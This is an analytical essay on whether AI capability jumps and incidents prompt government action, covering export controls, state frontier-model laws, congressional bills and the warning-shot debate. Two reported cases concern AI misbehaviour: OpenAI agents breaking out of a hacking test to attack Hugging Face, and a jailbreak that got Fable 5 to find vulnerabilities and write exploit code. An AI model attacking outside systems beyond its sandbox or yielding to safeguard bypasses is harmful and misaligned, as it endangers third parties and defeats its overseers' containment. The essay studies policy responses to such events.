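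The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Other sources also point to Amazon. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) identifies Amazon as the government's source, and Techdirt quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert who had seen the research, attributes it to Amazon.

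The two sides disagree about why a jailbreak led to export controls. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, drawing on Politico's reporting, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on 11 June. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. One of them later called the controls "a last resort". An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns. The risk intelligence company RANE (2026) adds that the White House reportedly feared Chinese access to the model.

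Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the order a misunderstanding. The company later tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and said all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, Amazon's report revealed no ability that the public lacked. The government left GPT-5.5, one of the eight models, on the market.

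Some observers suspected that the order against Anthropic was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* reports that Anthropic's relations with parts of the government had been improving, which makes this somewhat less likely. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners, so concern about cyberattacks evidently extended beyond Anthropic. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and we can't tell how much of that difference was due to the Pentagon dispute and how much to Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model.

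Amazon's warning appears to have set off the controls, and Anthropic's refusal appears to have made them more likely. No new capability appeared between 9 and 12 June. Capability still mattered as background, because officials had known since April what capabilities Fable 5's safeguards restricted. Without that knowledge, they would probably have sent a report about a few software flaws to a technical team.

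The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a letter in which the Commerce Secretary said the company had agreed to look for and address security risks.

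Ten days before the controls, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any power to stop a release. In late May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a threat came. The White House could impose the controls within a day because export control law already existed. That law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the controls could also cover foreigners living there.

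### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. The case became widely known only that October, when his mother sued the company. About three months later California state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill on companion chatbots, which became law in October 2025.

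A second lawsuit got a faster response. On 26 August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his death that April. By 16 September the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies to provide information about their chatbots' effects on children, and bereaved parents had testified to a Senate subcommittee. A Reuters report earlier in August also contributed. It revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day.

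No leap in ability explains the timing of either response. Officials acted after the harm became public, just as Congress had acted on drugs after American newspapers reported on thalidomide. The California bill also dealt directly with what had gone wrong by requiring companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. The reminder resembles California's earlier law requiring bots to identify themselves, so even this response had an earlier law to build on.

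In one sense the deaths depended on capability, since earlier chatbots were too poor at conversation for many people to become attached to them. But chatbots had improved in this way well before the lawsuits, so a government that responded only to new abilities would have had no reason to act in the autumn of 2025.

### Why did a resignation get more attention than a break-in?

On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability at the time. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers four days later. The attack was a warning shot, an incident that reveals a danger before the worst harm has happened. It showed that the agents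 could attack a real company and that OpenAI had failed to contain them.

Congress reacted slowly. Several members wrote to OpenAI over the following weeks, but Hawley did not send his letter until 9 September. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* also reports that six House members from both parties proposed a bill in July to require security audits. The article does not link the bill to the break-in, and such bills usually take more than two weeks to write.

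In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused the companies of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Within days, prominent Democrats and a smaller number of Republicans, including some who had rarely spoken about AI, called for new rules. The Korea Times describes the reaction as broader than those to earlier warnings by company staff.

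The summer recess cannot fully explain the difference, because the House was also in recess during the week of Coxon's announcement. But the details of the break-in had emerged gradually, and outside investigators published their findings only in late August. A resignation is also easier to understand than a failure in a testing environment. The resignation came after several incidents involving AI agents, so it fits Kingdon's observation that events have more effect when they reinforce an existing concern. The warning might have had much less effect without the break-in. If so, treating the two as separate trials would underestimate the break-in's effect.

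Amodei added to the pressure on 12 September with an essay saying that companies must slow development. The immediate effect of this pressure on Congress was a burst of statements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, Lieu wanted the House recalled, and Ro Khanna proposed criminal penalties and a ban on AI that improves itself. Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency session, and Trump said things would be fine.

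The warnings may have helped two measures, but they didn't start either one. California's legislature passed a bill on independent AI auditors in August, before Coxon spoke out, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, during the uproar. Senator Ted Cruz said that week that he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Majority Leader John Thune, but Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while".

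### What else was pushing governments in 2023?

Open letters are the most obvious alternative to ChatGPT as an explanation for government action on AI in 2023. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Altman, Amodei and several of the field's most famous scientists.

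In April the European Parliament's leading negotiators on the AI Act published their own letter, sharing some of the first letter's concerns and asking for an international summit. Britain announced such a summit on 7 June, a week after the extinction statement, although its prime minister had already met the heads of three AI companies in May. No government imposed the pause, and the letters seem to have had more effect on which risks officials discussed than on what they required of companies.

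In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an earlier letter, on making AI safe and beneficial, whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Musk. It helped attract money for research, but no burst of legislation followed, and two years later only five witnesses appeared at congressional AI hearings. Famous people signed both letters, but only in 2023 was there a product that voters could try. The product can't explain the whole difference, because the 2023 letter was also more alarming and asked for something more specific. But its central demand named GPT-4, so it's hard to treat the letter as independent of the capability shocks.

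Lobbying has the same problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* reports that 123 companies, universities and trade associations spent $94 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2023 on subjects including AI. That total covers all their lobbying, so they spent less on AI alone, perhaps much less. Altman met at least 100 lawmakers and suggested a licensing system, while most congressional proposals were for studies and commissions. Companies also have more reason to lobby once they expect legislation. Lobbying therefore probably explains the content of policy better than the timing of the surge. In May 2026, for example, a few phone calls halted Trump's order.

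Fear of fake images and recordings in elections began years before ChatGPT. Texas and California passed laws against deceptive political deepfakes in 2019. In April 2023 the Republican Party released an advertisement made with AI-generated images, and in September senators from both parties introduced a bill on such material. The approaching presidential election would have worried them even without chatbots, though better image generators made the worry more realistic. Election fears are the most independent of the rival causes, but they applied to a fairly narrow set of bills.

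A later incident shows how quickly that fear could lead to a binding decision. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. The commission already had legal power under that law, and it had done some of the groundwork in an inquiry into AI and automated calls that it began the previous November.

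News coverage of AI grew enormously after ChatGPT's release. This coverage is better seen as part of how a shock reaches officials than as a separate cause, because journalists were responding to the new technology. Coverage could still have made governments' response larger than the technology warranted. To test this, researchers would need to compare two similar capability jumps, one of which got less coverage because it happened to coincide with a bigger news story.

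### Who led the debate?

If a shock moves governments through public discussion, it matters who takes part in that discussion. *Setting the AI Agenda* examines this in Sweden, where parties have traditionally led public opinion. The researchers searched leading newspapers for opinion articles on AI from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. The other four had authors from both companies and universities.

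Three coders judged whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. The number of articles rose markedly from January 2023, especially the number about short-term risks such as biased policing software. Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and politicians wrote none of them. Most of the politicians' articles did not make risk a central argument.

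Swedish academics did more than politicians to interpret AI in these newspapers, but that does not show that they influenced policy. Opinion pages are a natural outlet for professors, while politicians can speak in parliament or on television. The numbers are also small enough for one person to affect them, since a single mathematician wrote four of the long-term risk articles. The study calls its findings preliminary, and they are most useful as a caution against assuming that politicians learn what a new AI system means by using it themselves.

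Schiff (2024, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*) asked more directly whether public attention comes before official attention. He collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He analyzed the weekly counts in two ways. The first measured whether two groups paid more attention in the same week, after adjusting for how each group's attention carries over from week to week. The second used all three groups' activity in the previous two weeks to predict each group's activity in the next.

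In weeks when public messages about AI were one standard deviation (a typical-sized fluctuation) higher, members of Congress posted about 22% more than usual about AI. A similar rise in congressional messages went with only about a 2% rise in public messages. A similar rise in newspaper articles went with a 13% rise in congressional messages. Results from the second method also suggested that the public led Congress, with earlier public attention accounting for 9–10% of the variation in congressional attention.

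These results suggest that Congress's attention to AI followed the public's even before ChatGPT, which supports one step in the shock view. But Schiff cautions that outside events could have influenced both groups. If AlphaGo or a scandal prompted the public to post on Monday and a congressman to post on Thursday, the data would look much the same. People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and posting on Twitter takes less effort than almost any other policy activity.

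Schiff also sorted the messages by subject. Public attention predicted an increase of about 20% in congressional attention when the subject was innovation and the economy. For ethics the estimate was 13%, which could be due to chance. He concludes that the public has no special influence on ethical questions. The figures don't establish that its influence is *weaker* there, because the difference between the two estimates could also easily be due to chance. More tellingly, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half over the three years, while its share of public messages rose only slightly. Much of members' concern about ethics must have come from elsewhere, such as researchers, campaigners or their own staff.

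### What can these cases show?

The table puts the main triggers side by side. The last column gives only early responses.

| Trigger | What was new | Who could see it | First official responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | A much larger language model | Mainly developers with access | No visible rise in hearings |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Free, easy access to a familiar kind of model | Anyone with a web browser | School restrictions and a resolution in January, an Italian ban in March, Altman's Senate hearing in May |
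| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Ability similar to o1's, from a Chinese company and free | Anyone | Restrictions on the app from the tenth day, and calls to compete harder |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Exceptional skill at finding software flaws | Selected companies | A bank meeting after three days, talks with Anthropic after ten, a voluntary scheme after eight weeks |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | A way around safeguards | Amazon, Anthropic and officials | Export controls about a day after Jassy's warning |
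| Companion chatbot deaths, public from October 2024 | Evidence of harm | The public, through lawsuits | A state bill in about three months, then a federal inquiry and a hearing within three weeks of a second lawsuit |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | An attack by AI agents on an outside company | The public, through company statements | Letters from members of Congress over several weeks |
| Insider warnings, September 2026 | Public accusations by AI researchers | Anyone | Statements from both parties within days, but no emergency session |

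We cannot tell from eight cases how often a capability jump leads to policy, or how large the average response is. Most of the cases were included because a policy response followed, as with the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, and this makes triggers look more powerful than they are. The later cases also occurred after governments had set up AI offices and lawmakers had learned the vocabulary, so a faster response in 2026 may be due as much to the preceding years as to the event.

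Even a small set of cases can rule out some general claims, because one clear exception is enough. GPT-3 was a large technical advance that did not move governments. Mythos moved them even though the public could not use it, and the chatbot deaths show that officials sometimes act without a new capability at all. In most of the cases where governments acted, officials noticed a consequence they already understood, such as a threat to banks, a Chinese rival or a dead child.

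The quickest binding measures, from Italy's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission and the Commerce Department, also all relied on powers that legislatures had granted earlier for purposes much broader than chatbots. This pattern supports a version of the combined view in which old legal powers matter as much as draft proposals. But it may also result from looking only at the first few weeks, when a government without such a power could hardly have done anything binding.

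A fairer test would start with a complete list of major model releases and reported incidents, including the forgotten ones. Researchers could record each event's novelty, harm and number of users without knowing what governments did next, and then count official responses over the following 60 days. They would also need to record which powers each government already had. With a few hundred events, they might be able to estimate how much each feature adds to the number of responses.

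## Do bursts of attention end in binding rules?

Most of the AI policies governments produced during the 2023 burst of attention were voluntary. The main exception in the United States was an executive order, which lasted less than 15 months. Binding American laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, came later, from state legislatures, after two or more years of drafting.

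### What became of the 2023 measures

Between September and December 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed "insight forums" with more than 150 executives, researchers and campaigners. At the first, Schumer asked his guests, who included Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, whether government had to play a part in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. In May 2024 the four senators published a "roadmap" that recommended at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and left regulation to the Senate's committees. The forums led to no binding rules, because Congress approved neither that sum nor a general AI law.

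Licensing did no better. Altman suggested it to the Senate in May 2023, and that September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required developers of the most advanced models to get a licence from a new independent body. It never came to a vote. One possible reason is that lawmakers' focus changed. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), which covers 28 AI hearings, found that they began the year talking about a new federal agency and ended it looking at specific harms in separate industries. Chamber of Progress is a coalition of technology companies and may have overstated a shift it welcomed. If the analysis is right, a year of learning made Congress less interested in the most ambitious proposal. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that compulsory approval before release would be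 disastrous for America's lead.

Congress did pass a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Legislators already understood that harm, so they could ban it without a theory of advanced AI.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, went further than the forums. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a proposed regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. Some of the order's effects on the government itself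 survived. Trump's April 2025 guidance kept the chief AI officers Biden had told agencies to appoint, along with extra checks on uses of AI that could affect people's rights or safety.

The international summits have lasted longer but have produced no binding rules. At Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration on AI risks. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The series then moved away from safety, as its changing names suggest. The AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was also voluntary.

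Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Both survived a change of government, and both employ people who know how to test frontier models, which improves governance readiness. But neither can force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) listed expanding CAISI's capacity among its four priorities for policymakers.

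### Why are orders so easy to undo?

A president can sign an order without a vote, directing executive branch staff and using powers that Congress has already granted. A federal statute is much harder to pass because it needs majorities in both chambers, the president's signature and, usually, the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Biden signed his AI order 11 months after ChatGPT's release, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department took about a day to restrict Anthropic's models.

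The next president can revoke an executive order as easily as it was issued. Repealing a statute takes the same majorities as passing one, so the obstacles that stop most bills also protect the few that pass. Regulations fall in between. Once an agency has formally adopted one, it usually has to propose the repeal, invite comments and give reasons that a court will accept. If the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule, the Trump administration would have taken longer to remove that part of Biden's policy.

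Executive orders also can't do everything a statute can. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump signed an order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal broadband money. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state laws over the following year were this order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of them was a statute, and Trump could not repeal a state's law by signing an order.

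Legislatures also undo their own laws. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed it. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a much narrower replacement, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original by the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. The original law's main duties had not yet taken effect, so companies could still hope to avoid the cost of complying, and nobody had come to rely on the law's protection. A law that had been in force for several years would probably have been harder to replace.

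### From a veto to laws in three states

In September 2023 Scott Wiener, a Democratic California state senator, published an outline of a safety bill for frontier models. The full bill, SB 1047, followed in February 2024. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire independent auditors and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue developers whose models caused a catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

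Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their final report in June 2025. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow their recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, much as companies had promised in Seoul, and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns, but it leaves out the vetoed bill's audits and shutdown requirement.

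No recent shock explains the timing of SB 53 well. DeepSeek's R1 had strengthened the case for developing AI quickly that January. The lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's death came in August, but it concerned chatbots' effects on vulnerable users, which SB 53 hardly addresses. The bill seems to have succeeded because it required less than SB 1047 and because experts the governor had chosen supported its general approach.

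New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after lawmakers agreed to replace much of the text with provisions close to California's. The act takes effect in January 2027. Trump had signed his order against state AI laws only days before Hochul signed, which gave her a reason not to. Here too, a text that another state had already adopted explains the outcome better than any recent shock.

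Illinois is harder to judge. Its SB 315 requires independent audits of certain large frontier developers, according to the trade group CCIA (2026). The bill passed in the same year as the Mythos announcement, which may have helped it pass. But California's SB 1047 had included compulsory audits two years earlier, so Mythos at most revived interest in that requirement.

The figures in the bills are better evidence than the bills' dates that drafters build on earlier work. Legislators seldom need to choose exactly 10²⁶ operations or $500 million, yet both figures recur. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that used both. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill that uses $500 million, along with SB 1047's $100 million.

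| Measure | Computing threshold | Money threshold | Time allowed for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | None | – |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ | $100 million in training costs | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 (signed 2025) | 10²⁶ | $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours |
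| Utah HB 286 (failed 2026) | 10²⁶ | $500 million in annual revenue, for the heaviest duties | 15 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill, 2026) | None | $100 million in training costs and $500 million earned from the system | 15 days |

Biden's order did not last, but drafters kept its computing threshold. Counting it as a complete failure would therefore miss some of its influence.

The Utah bill also shows that a well-drafted bill can still fail. It cleared a House committee without dissent in early 2026, but on 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia plans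 to bring the bill back.

ChatGPT had a lot to do with these laws. Few state legislators were thinking about frontier models before it came out, and Wiener published his outline less than ten months afterwards. SB 53 became law 34 months after ChatGPT's release. In the combined view's formula, people draft proposals at their own pace and a shock affects only how fast governments adopt them. For frontier models, the shock also seems to have prompted people to start drafting. If so, the delay of two or three years was mostly the time they needed to find a version that a governor would sign.

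### Why did the state count fall in 2026?

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The drop is puzzling if capability shocks drive policy, because Anthropic announced Mythos in April and attention to AI was high.

The legislative calendar may explain the whole difference. The gap of 12 laws equals Stanford HAI's 2025 total for Texas, whose legislature had no regular session in 2026. The exact match is partly luck, because Stanford HAI and Babwah Brennen's centre at New York University count laws somewhat differently, but there is no real decline once Texas is excluded from both years.

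The fall in the number of *states* is larger, from 39 to 29. Montana, Nevada and North Dakota also had no regular session, so with Texas they can account for at most four of the ten. Federal pressure could have discouraged some of the others, but Babwah Brennen looked for signs of this and found no simple pattern. About 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted AI laws, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. States without such laws stood to receive more broadband money on average ($921 million, against $742 million), but he expected that difference to reverse once California passed a law.

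Federal pressure may have had more effect on what states passed. Trump's order said that the federal government should not override state laws on child safety or data centres. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar products in the first half of the year, and 28 on data centres, while broad laws against algorithmic discrimination almost disappeared. But the chatbot laws also followed well-publicised deaths, and most built on laws that California and New York had passed in 2025. We can't tell how much the deaths, the earlier laws and the federal exemption each contributed.

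The count is a poor test of how states reacted to Mythos. Many sessions ended within weeks of the announcement, and most legislatures stop accepting new bills long before they adjourn. An announcement in April could help a pending bill pass but could rarely lead to a new one. After ChatGPT's release, the large rise in state laws came in the second year, so a response to Mythos should appear mainly in 2027.

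A count that stops in July also leaves out California's busiest period. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Newsom signed two bills on AI evaluators and auditors, 13 on children's safety online, seven on data centres and 13 more on AI. One of the last group stops employers from leaving decisions to discipline or dismiss workers entirely to AI.

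### Congress after the September warnings

Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay prompted demands for emergency legislation in September 2026, but Congress passed none. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The Senate usually fast-tracks bills by unanimous consent, which a single objection can defeat, so the blocked attempts don't show how a normal vote would have gone.

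The administration turned to voluntary promises again. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, oversight teams and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Biden had used much the same instrument in July 2023, three years and several shocks earlier, when he obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies.

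Even voluntary restraint can need help from legislators, because companies that agree with their competitors to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Four subscribers to AI services filed a lawsuit alleging this. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an effort to exempt AI from antitrust law.

Of the bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a general law on frontier models. In early June, before the Hugging Face break-in, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a broader draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). They introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan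 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. All of these appear in earlier state bills. The break-in's clearest contribution came in August, when Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought a September committee session and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

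The AI Kill Switch Act looks more like a reaction to the break-in. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI said its agents were responsible. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a very large system. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that gave it publicity. The sponsors may have written most of it before the attack, or they may have written it too quickly.

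Some later proposals went much further. Bills that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in late September would ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of models above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department was ready to regulate them. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both went to committee and neither has become law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bipartisan bill of 10 November that would replace the voluntary early access in Trump's June order with a compulsory 30-day review. An extension could double that period, but companies could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

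The November elections changed the prospects more than any of these bills did. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined the two, we can't tell how many voters were worried about advanced AI and how many about their electricity bills. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway.

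Trahan soon began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have stopped states from adding transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for developers. Her outline of 19 November would override only weaker state laws, and would require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Some incoming committee leaders are also slowing the Democrats' plans by lobbying against a special House panel on AI, because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

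On the same day, Moran, George Whitesides and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Beyer was among the members who described being stunned by ChatGPT in early 2023. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) cites the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that Congress needs to understand these risks better. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, even though the White House opposes regulation. A caucus can't pass laws, but its founders are preparing for the next policy window, in Kingdon's terms, by planning to bring experts and officials together to brief members soon after an incident.

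Congress came much closer to binding rules on chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had cleared three measures for the annual defence bill by 3 December. One would block sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for at least 18 months, another would require a way of tracking exported chips, and the third would restrict chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it had passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

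A scandal helped these measures, but it involved no new AI capability. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump intervened. Members of Congress had already been working on the three measures for months. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House had got a similar proposal removed from the defence bill. A year later the proposal's supporters had a new draft, the scandal had weakened their main opponent, and the annual bill gave them a fixed date. The statute would also limit a president's power to act alone, as the administration did when it loosened chip controls in December 2025.

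On 3 December, Trump signed a binding law that covers another AI subject, the electricity use of data centres. The law mainly speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, but it also requires new data centres to plan to pay for any increase in electricity demand or build their own supply (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Anger over electricity prices had built up gradually, and the bill also gave developers something they wanted. Neither was true of proposals to restrain frontier models, and four years after ChatGPT there was still no federal statute that did so.

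### Would a clearer warning make governments act?

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, gave a pessimistic answer in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), published eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. He argued from the response to COVID-19. Some experts had long worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The pandemic killed millions of people, cost trillions of dollars and showed what a new virus could do, even if no laboratory caused it. The research had few practitioners, relied heavily on public money and made almost nobody rich, so it should have been easy to ban. Yet the world was nowhere near a ban in October 2022, and the US government was still funding some of the work.

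Soares argued that AI is a much harder case because huge commercial interests favour going ahead and the reasons to expect a catastrophe are more abstract. If governments cannot manage the easier case after a real disaster, he reasoned, we should not expect them to manage AI after only a warning. He had some sympathy for the reply that better advisers would become more senior over time, but thought its defenders still had to explain why sensible people would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

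The first objection from other researchers was that COVID is a single example. On the forum LessWrong, where Soares posted as So8res, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at another that is objectively easier. Other commenters supported this with cases including the slow spread of nuclear weapons, the destruction of most chemical weapons and the repair of computer systems before the year 2000. Another commenter recalled a researcher's finding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. That would explain chemical weapons, which have limited military use, but it would also make AI hard to restrict, because many people want it.

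Another reply, from the commenter LawrenceC, was that governments might do useful things they already knew how to do, such as imposing sanctions on China. This has held up well. The United States restricted chip exports the day after Soares's post and has repeatedly used export restrictions since, while proposals for new kinds of regulation, such as licensing, have not passed Congress.

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers, said they had never mainly expected warning shots to move governments, and had hoped that companies would respond. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and shelved a release, which partly supports their view. But companies can reverse these decisions at any time, and the response was uneven. After the July break-in, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* found that Anthropic had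 endorsed an open letter on pacing development, but saw no sign of support from the heads of Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. In September, Hubinger himself backed Coxon's accusations against the companies.

People may also disagree about whether a warning has occurred. In a discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, one commenter quotes the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone else may see the same event as a minor, easily fixed bug. In a similar dispute over Fable 5 in June, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, while the government imposed export controls.

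Soares later gave preparation a larger role. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq. The attacks gave an opportunity to some American officials who already wanted to do this. A minor AI disaster might likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government were already prepared to propose one. Soares and Yudkowsky also concede that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research. Trump signed an order to that effect in May 2025, five years after the pandemic began. The order is some evidence that a shock can have a delayed effect, though a later president could revoke it.

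No warning since 2022 has yet produced an American federal law that restrains the development of frontier models, let alone an international ban. This supports Soares on the point he cared about most. But California and New York have passed binding laws that probably would not exist without the burst of attention in 2023, so the record does not support the stronger claim that warnings change nothing. Those laws mostly require disclosure, and disclosure rules are much easier to pass than limits on what companies can build.

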